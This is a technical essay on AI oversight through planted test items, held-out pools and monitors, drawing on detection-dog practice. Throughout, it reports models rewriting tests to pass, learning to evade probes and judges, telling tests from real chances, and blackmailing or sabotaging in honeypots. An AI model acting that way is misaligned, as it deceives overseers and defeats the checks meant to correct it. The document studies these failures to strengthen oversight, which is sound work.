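Even if a planted situation perfectly imitates a real one, a model can guess that it is a test when the real situation is much rarer. Suppose a model gets a real chance to copy itself to an outside server once in 10 million conversations, and an overseer plants such a chance once in 100,000. There will be 100 planted chances for every real one, so a model that knew these rates and assumed every such chance was a test would be right about 99% of the time.

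Planting fewer checks would make each one more believable, but the overseer would learn less. Waiting for real cases to appear in recorded traffic doesn't work either, because a simulation built from a million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of including an event that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to lead to trouble, then correcting the estimate for the bias. Old conversations will still contain few of the opportunities that a new model's new abilities create.

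If the model can't tell a planted opportunity to misbehave from a real one, Souly and colleagues' argument applies, and good behaviour in the test should carry over to real opportunities. But a real opportunity may come with evidence that a test can't safely supply. A model that moves a small sum of money and then sees a stranger react to it on a public website has good reason to think the situation is real. An overseer can imitate the bank's response but not the entire outside world. A model that waited for such evidence before misbehaving would pass every planted test.

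Dog trainers face a physical version of this limit. Waggoner points out that many of the sites most attractive to terrorists strongly discourage or forbid bringing in explosives, even for training. Trainers are therefore least able to plant real explosives where missing them would do the most harm.

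## Using the results to measure or to train

When a system fails a planted check, the overseer can either record the failure without changing the system or use the failure to change it. A change may improve the system, but it also alters what the next round of checks will measure. The rat trainers who gave no food on test days kept these two uses separate.

### Five responses to a failure

Suppose a model that writes software rewrites a test to make its code pass. The overseer has five main options.

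| Response | Effect on the system | Effect on the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Record the failure only | None | Comparable with the last estimate if the new items are similar |
| Drop the answer from training | This answer teaches nothing, but the other answers to the same task still do | The item no longer gives an independent measurement |
| Penalise the answer | Similar answers become less likely, at least where the check can detect them | The item is used up, and the remaining failures may be harder to detect |
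| Repair the task | The opportunity disappears from that task | Old and new results are not comparable |
| Stop, and return to an earlier version | The faulty version goes out of use | The overseer needs fresh items, because the old ones decided which version survived |

Only recording the results gives the cleanest estimate, but the system keeps making the same mistake in real work. This approach suits a short measuring period before the overseer decides what to change. After repairing a task, the overseer can restore the comparison by also running the old version of the system on it.

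Anyone setting a rule for when to stop a model should first calculate how often the rule would stop it. If a model errs on 2% of its work and faces 20 planted items a month, a rule that stops it after one failure would do so in 33% of months. Requiring two failures in a month reduces that to 6%, and would still stop a model with a 10% error rate in 61% of months. For conduct that could do serious harm, one failure may be enough reason to stop.

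### Separate pools for training and measuring

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) gives an example of what a developer can lose by training on a check. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one with the aims its developers intended. Suppose also that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones will pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer can get those odds by holding the test back until training ends and discarding every model that fails.

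If the developer instead trains each model to pass, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to do so, nearly every model will pass. The chance that a passing model is aligned then stays at about 10%. MacDermott thinks this outcome is likely but notes that it doesn't follow mathematically. Discarding models that fail is also expensive. Only 18% of the models in the example pass, so the developer would need five or six full training runs on average to get one that passes.

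A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, objects that training on a test can also produce more aligned models. The odds that a passing model is aligned are the odds before the test, multiplied by the pass rate of aligned models and divided by that of misaligned ones. In MacDermott's example, this is (10/90) × (90/10), or even odds. Suppose training on the test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, and every model now passes. A passing model then has a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% without the training.

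Both arguments can be right, because they describe different effects of the same training. But once every model passes, the developer can't use the test to tell whether 60% or 10% of the models are aligned, and needs a different check to find out whether the training worked.

The overseer should therefore divide the planted items into a training pool and a held-out pool before any training begins. Items from the same template or source document should go in the same pool, because a model could otherwise do well on the held-out items by learning the template. The held-out results must also stay out of the training data.

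Dividing the items between measurement and training makes each estimate less precise. If the organisation that plants 240 items a year used them all for measurement and found no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.2%. If half the items went to training and it found no errors on the other 120, the bound would be about 2.5%.

A held-out pool also becomes less reliable for measuring error rates when developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true error rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on 100 items. If their errors are independent, the best-scoring version will show an error rate of about 5% by luck. The developer can use one held-out pool to choose a version and a second, unused pool to estimate that version's error rate.

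In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model with an AI judge's score, plus a bonus whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. In six of eight settings, the model learned to pursue the bonus. Measuring the judge's score separately revealed this during training, because that score levelled off or fell while the total reward kept rising.

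In the six cases, the hacking began between training steps 68 and 478. A developer who compared the two scores only at step 100 would have missed four of them, so held-out checks have to continue throughout training. In this experiment, the judge's score without the bonus was still part of the reward, and the judge itself may have been biased. Ideally, a held-out measure would come from a source that isn't used in the reward.

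### Why removing every confirmed hack was not enough

Dropping bad answers seems safer than penalising them, because the model then gets no direct signal about what the overseer can detect. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested both approaches on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026).

Their main task used programming problems, and each prompt included a note that a function called "run_tests" would check the solution. If the model wrote its own function with that name, that function replaced the real one, and a wrong solution could pass. Nobody told the model to do this, but without any intervention it learned the hack in every run.

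The researchers also had the real tests, so they could identify every successful hack. In one experiment, they removed all of these hacks from training, but hacking still emerged in four of ten runs.

This could happen because of how a hack was defined. An answer counted as a hack only if it replaced the test, passed its own version and had a wrong solution. Some of the remaining answers replaced the test but failed their own version. Others replaced the test and also solved the problem, so they earned the full reward. Neither kind was penalised for replacing the test, and training on the correct ones could make the model more likely to do it again.

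An invented group of 16 answers shows the difference between dropping and penalising. In Wong and colleagues' scheme, an answer that passes gets a reward of 3.5, and one that runs but fails gets 0.5. A penalty of 3 reduces the reward for a confirmed hack to 0.5. Group-relative policy optimisation, the training method described earlier, would give the answers the following advantages.

| Answer | Number | No action | Confirmed hacks dropped | Confirmed hacks penalised |
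|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, replaces the test and passes | 8 | +0.77 | None | −0.38 |
| Correct, replaces the test | 1 | +0.77 | +1.73 | +2.65 |
| Correct, leaves the test alone | 1 | +0.77 | +1.73 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, leaves the test alone | 6 | −1.29 | −0.58 | −0.38 |
| **Total for the nine that replace the test** | | **+6.97** | **+1.73** | **−0.38** |

Dropping the hacks only weakens the push towards replacing the test. Penalising them reverses it here, but only slightly, because the one correct answer that replaced the test still gets a large advantage.

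An overseer can avoid the problem by scoring conduct separately from the answer. In this task, the overseer would drop or penalise every answer that replaces the test, whether or not the solution is right. Wong and colleagues did something similar in later experiments by setting their monitor to flag answers more readily, so that it would also catch many of the attempts. A dog trainer faces the same choice when a dog makes a correct alert by watching the handler, because rewarding the alert with food also rewards the watching.

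### Penalties from imperfect monitors

Most overseers don't have the real tests and must rely on a monitor that makes mistakes. Wong and colleagues tried two such monitors, a probe that reads the model's internal activations and a larger language model that acts as a judge. They also simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the true labels.

| Monitor | Accuracy before training | Hacks caught | Other answers flagged |
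|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 10% |
| Language-model judge | 86% | 67% | 4% |
| Simulated monitor | 70% | 70% | 30% |

When the researchers penalised every flagged answer, most runs with the probe or the judge still ended in hacking. The simulated monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well, despite flagging far more honest work. It had an advantage over the probe because it caught more hacks at the start. But it caught only slightly more than the judge, so the better explanation for how it compared with the judge is that random errors have no pattern for a model to learn.

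Even random errors can leave hacking worthwhile. Wong and colleagues calculate that, with a simulated monitor that is 90% accurate, a hack earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. By the same arithmetic, a hack earns more on average than an honest attempt once accuracy falls below about 83%.

The real monitors became less accurate as the model learned. When the judge monitored the runs, 29% of hacks had a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs, and 21% had printed lines that looked like test results, also up from 5%. The judge missed hacks with these features slightly more often, although each feature alone was only weakly associated with its errors.

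When trained with a penalty from the probe, the model first used hacks that the probe already tended to miss. Its internal activations then shifted, so the probe gave the same text a lower score than it would have given using the original model's activations. The probe affected training only through the penalty, which was enough to cause this shift.

A monitor used for training can't also be used to show that its own grading still works, and a second monitor is less independent than it seems. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%, although none of them was used in training. An overseer who held out one of those judges as a measure would have noticed a problem only by comparing its verdicts with known answers.

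Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better, but they also made evasion a larger part of what the model learned. When the penalty was twice the reward for a correct solution and rose in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that the probe rarely flagged. One just printed "Hello, world!".

Dropping the answers that the probe flagged, instead of penalising them, prevented the shift in activations, but the model could still learn hacks that the probe missed from the start. With the judge, dropping answers was no better than penalising them. The choice therefore depends partly on the monitor, and Wong and colleagues recommend dropping answers when the monitor is a probe.

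Penalties can make a measurement unreliable even when the model never hacks. In one run, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of answers at the start, all wrongly. By the end it flagged almost none, partly because the activations had shifted. Using the same probe afterwards as evidence of good conduct would be risky, though a developer might welcome the drop in false alerts.

The researchers also tried easier problems, which the model could solve honestly more often, and the share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%. They then combined easier tasks with more sensitive monitors, and either used a stronger judge or dropped answers that a probe flagged.

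In a medical task whose reward gave half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, this reduced such agreement to the level of a model trained without that credit. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the improved judge cut the rate of invented detail by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. That probe had caught 68% of hacks in testing before training, but caught about 30% of those that emerged during it.

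These experiments used one small model and loopholes that the researchers already understood. None of the methods removed hacking completely without some loss of performance. Closing a loophole, for example by protecting the test function, is better than trying to detect its use when the overseer can do so.

### Checks that can only prove an answer wrong

Many checks are reliable in only one direction. If a program fails a valid test, it has a fault, but a program that passes may still have a fault the test doesn't cover. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call this one-sided verifiability in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. They measured how often three kinds of check let wrong answers through, before any training against them. These are the results for Qwen3-4B.

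| Task collection | Check | Wrong answers rejected | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and basic rules | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model looks for errors in its own answer | 12.5% | 46.3% |

Every answer that the tests and rules rejected was wrong, because a correct answer must satisfy them. When the model checked its own mathematics, 95.8% of the answers it rejected were wrong. The reliability of an acceptance depends on how common wrong answers are, just as the reliability of a dog's alert depends on how common the target is. The public tests rejected a similar share of wrong answers in both programming collections, but a larger share of the accepted answers were wrong on TACO, which is much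 harder for the model.

A known negative in dog work is similarly one-sided, because a correct all-clear doesn't show that the dog can find anything. A trainer who only ever punished alerts on blanks could end up with a dog that never alerts. A canary task has the same limitation, because an honest failure on it is little evidence of whether the model can do solvable work.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not account for the asymmetry and rewards all accepted answers, including wrong ones. Xu and colleagues' method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), makes rejected answers less likely and gives no direct reward to accepted ones.

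Pushing down the probability of rejected answers creates the same problem as punishing alerts, because it doesn't specify what should replace them. One of NOPO's two safeguards weakens the push on a rejected answer as the model becomes less likely to give it. In the simplest version, the strength of the push is 2*ρ*/(1 + *ρ*), where *ρ* is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The strength is 1 at the start, about 0.67 when the probability has halved and about 0.18 when it has fallen to a tenth.

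The other safeguard multiplies the push by the share of the group's answers that the check accepted. If the check accepts 4 of 16 answers, the push on the other 12 is a quarter of its full strength. If it rejects all 16, the method skips the problem, since the model has produced nothing that might be right.

The results depend on how many attempts the user can make. Xu and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of several answers to a CodeContests problem was correct.

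| Attempts | Original model | Ordinary training (GRPO) | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO kept a wider range of possible solutions, but ordinary training was much better at getting the first answer right. Sixteen attempts help only if someone can recognise the correct one, and an overseer with a one-sided check often can't. NOPO is therefore more useful for finding candidate solutions that an expert or a fuller set of tests will check than for producing single answers that nobody will check.

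A one-sided check also has to reject enough wrong answers to be useful for training. In the main comparison of final scores, NOPO scored lower than ordinary training only once, on OlympiadBench with a larger model whose self-check rejected just 8.8% of its wrong answers.

### Whether good conduct spreads to unchecked work

Training on planted items is much more useful if the improvement carries over to work that the overseer can't check. A dog searches for vanillin the same way it searches for explosives. With a language model, it is harder to tell from outside whether two tasks depend on the same habit.

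In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic with three honeypots, fictional scenarios in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then trained versions of it on different kinds of examples.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
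|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with good conduct | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same kind of examples, but more of them | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the last set, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so the examples looked quite unlike the test. Training on them still matched the best result from honeypot training, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of conduct. Training on scenarios like the test improved the honeypot scores without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits.

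The researchers had Claude rewrite the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, little better than with no training, so the subject of the examples was not enough on its own. This supports their view that explanations of why an action is right carry over better than examples of the action alone.

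However, the honeypots were not entirely independent of the advice training, because the researchers compared many sets of examples on these scores. Some of the advantage could come from choosing the set that scored best. The broader assessment is stronger evidence because it covers conduct that the honeypots don't.

Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

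Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, this combination reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not focus on blackmail. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from a similar idea. Researchers trained a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI before its final stages of training. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in settings close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. The choice of documents made little difference on more realistic tests of chat and agent work.

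The two companies used different models and documents, and their later training also differed. After training on the documents, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning on tasks designed to discourage harm, which would tend to preserve good conduct. Training in reasoning has a different purpose. The results may therefore conflict because of the later training, so a developer should repeat the held-out checks after all training is finished.

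A more recent success has the same gap. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude designed training to correct ten kinds of misconduct, such as deception and violations of privacy. The training improved benchmark scores for all ten without reducing the models' abilities. But Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

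In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that, in the company's wider experience, alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update came seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' report, so broader training had evidently not solved the problem.

Bad habits can spread to other tasks too. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to exploit the scoring of programming tasks. Its tendency to agree with users' mistakes rose by 22.5%, although nothing in its training rewarded that. A detector trained on one kind of exploit also helped to suppress others, which is more useful to an overseer. Bad habits don't always spread either, since the cheating that gpt-oss-20b learned on short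 coding tasks appeared only slightly on larger ones.

None of these experiments measured behavior on work that nobody could check. A reviewer's opinion can't easily replace that measurement. The Redwood Research essay reports that AI write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that a model had done work it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewers were told to look for that exact kind of cheating.

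An overseer can get some evidence of how training affects uncheckable work by leaving one kind of checkable work out of the training. Suppose a model does coding, data analysis and literature reviews, and the overseer trains it on planted items from the first two only. The overseer can then use planted literature reviews to measure how far the improvement spreads. If the failure rate falls from 20% to 5% on coding and data analysis, and from 20% to 17% on literature reviews, about a fifth of the improvement has carried over.

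Detecting an effect this small takes a large held-out pool. The overseer would need about 2,600 items before training and another 2,600 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 17% at the usual 5% significance level. A fall from 20% to 10% would need only about 200 each time. The excluded work should also resemble the uncheckable work as closely as possible in length, subject and difficulty. Even then, results on literature reviews that an expert can verify in a day may still be a poor guide to results on reviews that no expert can verify.

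## A worked oversight plan and what it takes from dog practice

Suppose an organisation's model writes 10,000 literature reports a week. A user asks a question, such as whether a drug prevents migraines. The model searches an archive of papers and either reports a study that answers the question or reports that there isn't one. Each week, staff can prepare 200 planted items and fully review 100 real reports.

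The plan keeps nearly all the rules from dog practice about what an overseer can conclude from a result, because they apply to any worker whose answers are hard to check. It keeps few of the rules meant to keep a dog willing to search, because those depend on how animals learn.

### Choosing the 200 items

| Planted item | What staff prepare | Held out for measuring | Used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
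| Known positive | A question that one study in the archive answers | 60 | 20 |
| Known negative | A similar question, with the study removed from the archive | 60 | 20 |
| Canary | A question about a figure that the paper doesn't give, with an invented number in the answer key | 10 | 0 |
| Honeypot | A chance to hide a gap, such as a request to read 40 papers when five won't open | 30 | 0 |

Staff start with questions that users recently asked. To make a blank, they remove the study that answers the question, and any paper that discusses that study, from the copy of the archive the model will search. The study should be newer than the model's training data, or the model may answer from memory.

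Blanks carry over from dog practice unchanged, because a model that always claimed to have found a study could get every known positive right.

The rule that a test should match the job also carries over unchanged, because an error rate measured on one kind of work applies only to similar work. In *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches*, dogs that already had some ability to recognise the explosives found only 27% of them in sealed parcels before practising that task, and 61% afterwards. Staff should therefore choose questions that match the week's real requests in subject and difficulty.

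Dog trainers choose the ratio of positives to blanks partly to keep the dog searching, but here the ratio only determines how precisely staff can measure each kind of error. An organisation that worried more about false claims than missed studies could hold out 30 positives and 90 blanks. If a week's checks found no errors, the true rate of missed studies could still be as high as 9.5% and the rate of false claims 3.3%, compared with 4.9% for both under the equal split.

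Canaries have no close equivalent in dog work. Each canary is an invented number in the answer key for a figure that the paper doesn't give. The correct response is to report that the figure is missing, so a report containing the invented number almost certainly drew on the key. If a fifth of the answers had leaked, ten canaries would have an 89% chance of revealing the leak.

The held-out share is 80%. The rat trainers separated test days from training days because a test is also an experience for a rat. A test doesn't change a model's parameters unless someone later trains on the transcript, so the model needs no recovery days. But staff must keep held-out transcripts out of the training data. All the honeypots are held out because training on similar ones can improve the score without improving conduct elsewhere, as Anthropic found with Claude.

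### Who knows the answers

One person writes an item and its answer key, and a program sends the question to the model through an ordinary user account. Graders then fill in a short form for every planted report and the 100 real ones, without knowing which are which. On each form, they record which study the report is based on, what result it states and what gaps it mentions. A program compares a grader's answers with the key only after the grader submits the form.

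The order matters in animal work too. *Pouched Rats' Detection of Tuberculosis in Human Sputum* describes sessions in which seven of the 70 samples were known positives. When a rat paused over a sample for five seconds, the experimenter reported the pause to a second person, who only then said whether the sample was a known positive.

Blinding the grader carries over from dog work, but for a narrower reason. Although a grader can't influence a finished report the way a handler's movements can influence a dog, a grader who knows that an item is a blank may read a vague sentence as a correct all-clear. The person who writes the item could influence the model, since unusual wording may reveal that it is a test. The plan therefore reuses the wording of real requests, and staff keep the answer key on a computer that the model cannot reach.

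A panel of AI graders would be cheaper, but AI graders tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, cites a finding that the votes of nine leading AI judges are worth about as much as two independent votes.

### Failure to search and false claims

The score sheet has separate columns for missed studies and false claims. A missed study counts as a search failure if the log shows that the model never opened it, and as a recognition failure if the model opened it but left it out. The Texas Tech experiments made the same distinction with dogs.

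The distinction also applies to models because the remedies differ. The dogs stopped searching because it rarely led to food, whereas a model might stop because a search tool returned an error or because its training rewarded short reports. Planting more positives helps with a dog that has stopped searching, but it won't repair a broken search tool.

A report that never arrives counts as a failure to search, as a timeout did for the dogs. Staff record "can't tell" replies and questions to the user in a separate column, so that they notice if such replies become more common.

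### Reading a week's results

The table gives the results at 95% confidence for a clean week and for a week with three failures on one kind of check.

| Check | Number | True rate after no failures | True rate after three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positives missed | 60 | Up to 4.9% | 1.0% to 13.9% |
| False claims on blanks | 60 | Up to 4.9% | 1.0% to 13.9% |
| Honeypots failed | 30 | Up to 9.5% | 2.1% to 26.5% |
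| Canaries passed | 10 | Up to 26% | 7% to 65% |
| Faults in real reports | 100 | Up to 3.0% | 0.6% to 8.5% |

If the reviewers find no faults in a week, there could still be about 300 faulty reports among the 10,000. If they notice only 80% of faults, there could be about 370. If they find three faults, the best estimate is 300 faulty reports, and anything from about 60 to 850 is plausible.

If all three failures are false claims on blanks, and 2,000 of the week's real questions have no study that answers them, the best estimate is 100 false claims that week, with a range of about 20 to 280.

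Three failures spread over three kinds of check reveal much less. A single failure in 60 checks is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from below 0.1% to about 9%. Even three in 60 don't prove that anything has changed, because a model with a steady 2% failure rate will have three or more in 12% of weeks. They justify an investigation, but stopping the model on that evidence alone would often be a mistake. With a canary, a single pass is enough to start an audit.

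The first step is to recheck the items. If 2% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail about one of the 60 items each week.

In the second step, staff can give a failed question to 200 fresh copies of the model. A kennel has no equivalent, because a dog may remember where it found the target. If 190 of the copies fail, something in the question or the archive regularly misleads the model. If four fail, the original failure was a rare slip. Runs on this scale are routine in research. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, drew 500 answers under each condition to measure how often a model repeated an earlier attempt.

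Repeated runs can't replace new questions, because answers to the same question tend to fail together. If *m* questions are each run *k* times, and the correlation between runs of the same question is *ρ*, the runs give about as much information as *mk*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, running 60 questions eight times each is equivalent to asking about 107 independent questions, and more runs could never raise that number above 120.

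Staff should also compare planted items with real reports, counting only the kinds of fault that both can reveal. Suppose the model makes no errors on the 120 held-out positives and blanks, but reviewers find three such errors in 100 real reports. If the true error rates were equal, all three errors would fall among the real reports about 9% of the time. The chance of this happening four weeks in a row would be less than 1 in 10,000, so if it did, staff should conclude that the planted items are easier than real work or that the model recognises them.

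Results from different weeks can be combined while the model, its instructions and the mix of questions stay the same. Four weeks without a miss would reduce the upper bound on the share of studies missed from 4.9% to 1.2%. A dog's record from last month is weaker evidence about the dog today, because the dog has kept learning.

Some developers change their models too often to combine results from several weeks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. At that pace, a week would include 33 versions, and the 60 held-out positives would provide fewer than two for each. An organisation that wants a bound on the current version has to keep that version in use for longer, or test each new one before releasing it.

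### Why the model needs no rewards at work

A model with fixed parameters can't lose a learned response when rewards stop, as APOPO's rats did, so the plan drops the practice of planting targets to keep the worker motivated.

The plan plants 80 known positives among 10,000 reports a week, or about 0.8%. The rats in *Tuberculosis detection by pouched rats* needed chances of food on at least 4% of their samples, but that figure depends on how long rats will work between portions of food, so it can't be used to set a rate for models. Applying it here would require 400 known positives a week, twice the total number of known-answer reports the staff can prepare.

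The rarity of targets can also affect how readily an animal reports them. *Influences of indication response requirement and target prevalence on dogs' performance* found that as targets became rarer, dogs were still just as able to detect them but became more inclined to indicate that no target was present. A model that starts each report afresh can't be influenced in this way by the previous 500 reports.

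Researchers often find the same shift in people, so it can affect the human reviewers too. The plan therefore includes known faults among the reports they check. Staff can reuse reports that failed on retired items. Replacing ten of the 100 real reports with these would raise the upper bound on the fault rate in real work after a clean week only from 3.0% to 3.3%.

Some models read notes on their past work before starting a new job, and those notes can change their behaviour without changing their parameters. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) showed language models their earlier answers with numerical scores. The answers improved as the record grew, and the researchers concluded that the models were doing reinforcement learning.

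Kwon and colleagues found a similar improvement on programming problems and simulated science tasks, then altered the scores. Reversing the scores, so that the best attempts looked worst, left most of the improvement intact, and removing them made almost no difference. In a stricter comparison, a model did better with true scores than with random or reversed ones in only 14 of 360 cases.

If the scores have so little effect, a record of unrewarded work is unlikely to discourage a model the way it would a dog. But the model might copy what it reads. Showing a model its earlier attempts raised the share of answers that matched one of them from 16% to 34%. When the attempts were shown without scores, matches to the worst attempt increased more than matches to the best. Staff should therefore keep failed reports out of the model's notes. The experiments used small and mid-range models and at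 most 50 attempts, so a stronger model with a longer record might respond more to the scores.

### Unrewarded answers during training

When the organisation trains its next version, the effect of withholding a reward depends on the algorithm. The table shows what happens to a group of four reports under group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), described earlier.

| Rewards for four reports | Advantages | Effect of training |
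|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | The unrewarded reports become less likely |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | None |

*ExTra* (2026) proves that a group with equal rewards contributes nothing to the part of the update that depends on reward. If the developer also penalises the model for drifting from its original version, only that penalty remains.

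A rat that gets no food for any of its scratches will scratch less. According to Rescorla and Wagner's influential theory of conditioning, animals learn by correcting errors in their predictions, and missing food weakens a behaviour because the animal had come to expect it. In GRPO, rewards from earlier training create no such expectation, because the method compares an answer only with others in its group.

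Other algorithms may come closer to reproducing extinction. *BV-Blend* (2026) uses baselines that draw on past rewards. With a simple baseline of that kind, if reports on a question had averaged 0.8 and a whole group then earned 0, every answer would fall 0.8 below the baseline. Training would work to make all of those answers less likely until the baseline had fallen too.

Equal rewards also affect the choice of training items. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO learns only from questions on which some answers earn more than others. If each answer is independently correct with probability *s*, all *G* answers in a group will earn the same reward with probability *s*ᴳ + (1 − *s*)ᴳ. For a group of 16 and a model that is right 98% of the time, this is 72%, so only about 11 of 40 equally easy training items would teach the model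 anything.

An easy find still earns a dog its food and gives it a reason to keep searching, but a model learns little from an easy item. Staff should first try each candidate item on 16 copies of the model and keep those it gets right about half the time. The held-out items should still match the difficulty of real work.

Some training methods still get a signal from equal groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) mentions one, RL-ZVP, that uses the model's uncertainty about each token. A developer should check which method is in use before assuming that unrewarded groups have no effect.

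Discarding an answer is different from giving it a reward of zero. Cursor originally discarded examples in which its model, Composer, made an invalid tool call, such as a faulty request to open a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was penalized for failures but not for discarded attempts. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write.

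The organisation should therefore decide which questions count towards training before the model answers them. It can leave out a real question whose answer nobody can confirm, as long as it leaves out every answer to that question. An unfinished report on a planted training item counts as a failure.

### Thinner rewards and the dose of known answers

Trainers can prepare dogs for rare targets through the partial reinforcement effect, which has no established counterpart in the training of language models.

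Suppose a program withholds the reward from half of the correct answers at random. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors in rewards scale the learning signal by *J* = 1 − *ρ*⁺ − *ρ*⁻, where *ρ*⁺ is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward and *ρ*⁻ is the share of correct answers that don't. Here *J* is 0.5, so the main effect is slower learning. (Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the figure somewhat.)

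Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their training rewards, but some tolerate less than others. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which one model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with 40% of the rewards reversed, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

They also describe the closest thing to an experiment on intermittent reward. A checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a feature earned the reward only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

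That experiment tested whether a model acquires a behaviour, whereas the partial reinforcement effect concerns how long a behaviour lasts after rewards stop. A direct test would train one copy with a reward for every correct answer and another with a reward for half of them, then stop all rewards. Under ordinary GRPO, every answer in a group would then get the same reward, so neither copy would lose the behaviour for lack of reward. The plan leaves out thinning and gives a reward for every training answer that staff have confirmed as correct.

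Known answers are still useful in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used language models' judgements as rewards and found that prolonged training led to reward hacking. Adding occasional known answers reduced the problem. Moya and colleagues also reduced reward hacking by auditing about a quarter of the accepted answers, but they didn't try a smaller share.

In these experiments, the known answers corrected what the model was learning, whereas the rats' food kept them working, so the rats' minimum is no guide here either. The organisation could find its own minimum by training copies of the model with different shares of known answers and comparing them on held-out items, much as the tuberculosis researchers did with their rats. It could train all the copies at once from the same starting point, so fatigue and age would not affect the result.

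### Overseers as handlers

Scientific American has published a popular version of the animal analogy, in which AI systems are easier to compare to animals we train than to something superhuman. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, develops the idea for opaque AI systems, especially in the military, and argues that the people in charge should think of themselves as handlers. A handler doesn't need to understand a dog's brain, but learns from experience when the dog is likely to go wrong and is responsible for deciding to let it off the leash.

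The plan usefully names one person who can stop the model and who answers for leaving it in use. Relying on familiarity with the model, as a handler does with a dog, is riskier because staff see only 1% of the real reports and training can make a faulty report more convincing. Familiarity isn't enough with dogs either, since experienced handlers called alerts in rooms with no target. Wood acknowledges that familiarity may not lead directly to accurate prediction.

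Wood also says the analogy fails in places, because a fault in one AI system can spread across a network and an AI system's mistake is more likely than an animal's to point to a wider failing. Ellis, Mulder and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of African giant pouched rats detecting Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, found that individual rats were highly consistent with themselves but showed only fair agreement with one another, so a second rat may notice what the first one missed. Copies of a model differ less from each other than rats do, and a second copy will often repeat the first one's mistake.

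After a confirmed fault, a dog trainer would usually work with the dog that made the mistake. Under the plan, if a reviewer finds that the model has misread a certain kind of table, staff should search all 10,000 reports for that kind of table, because the same model wrote them all.

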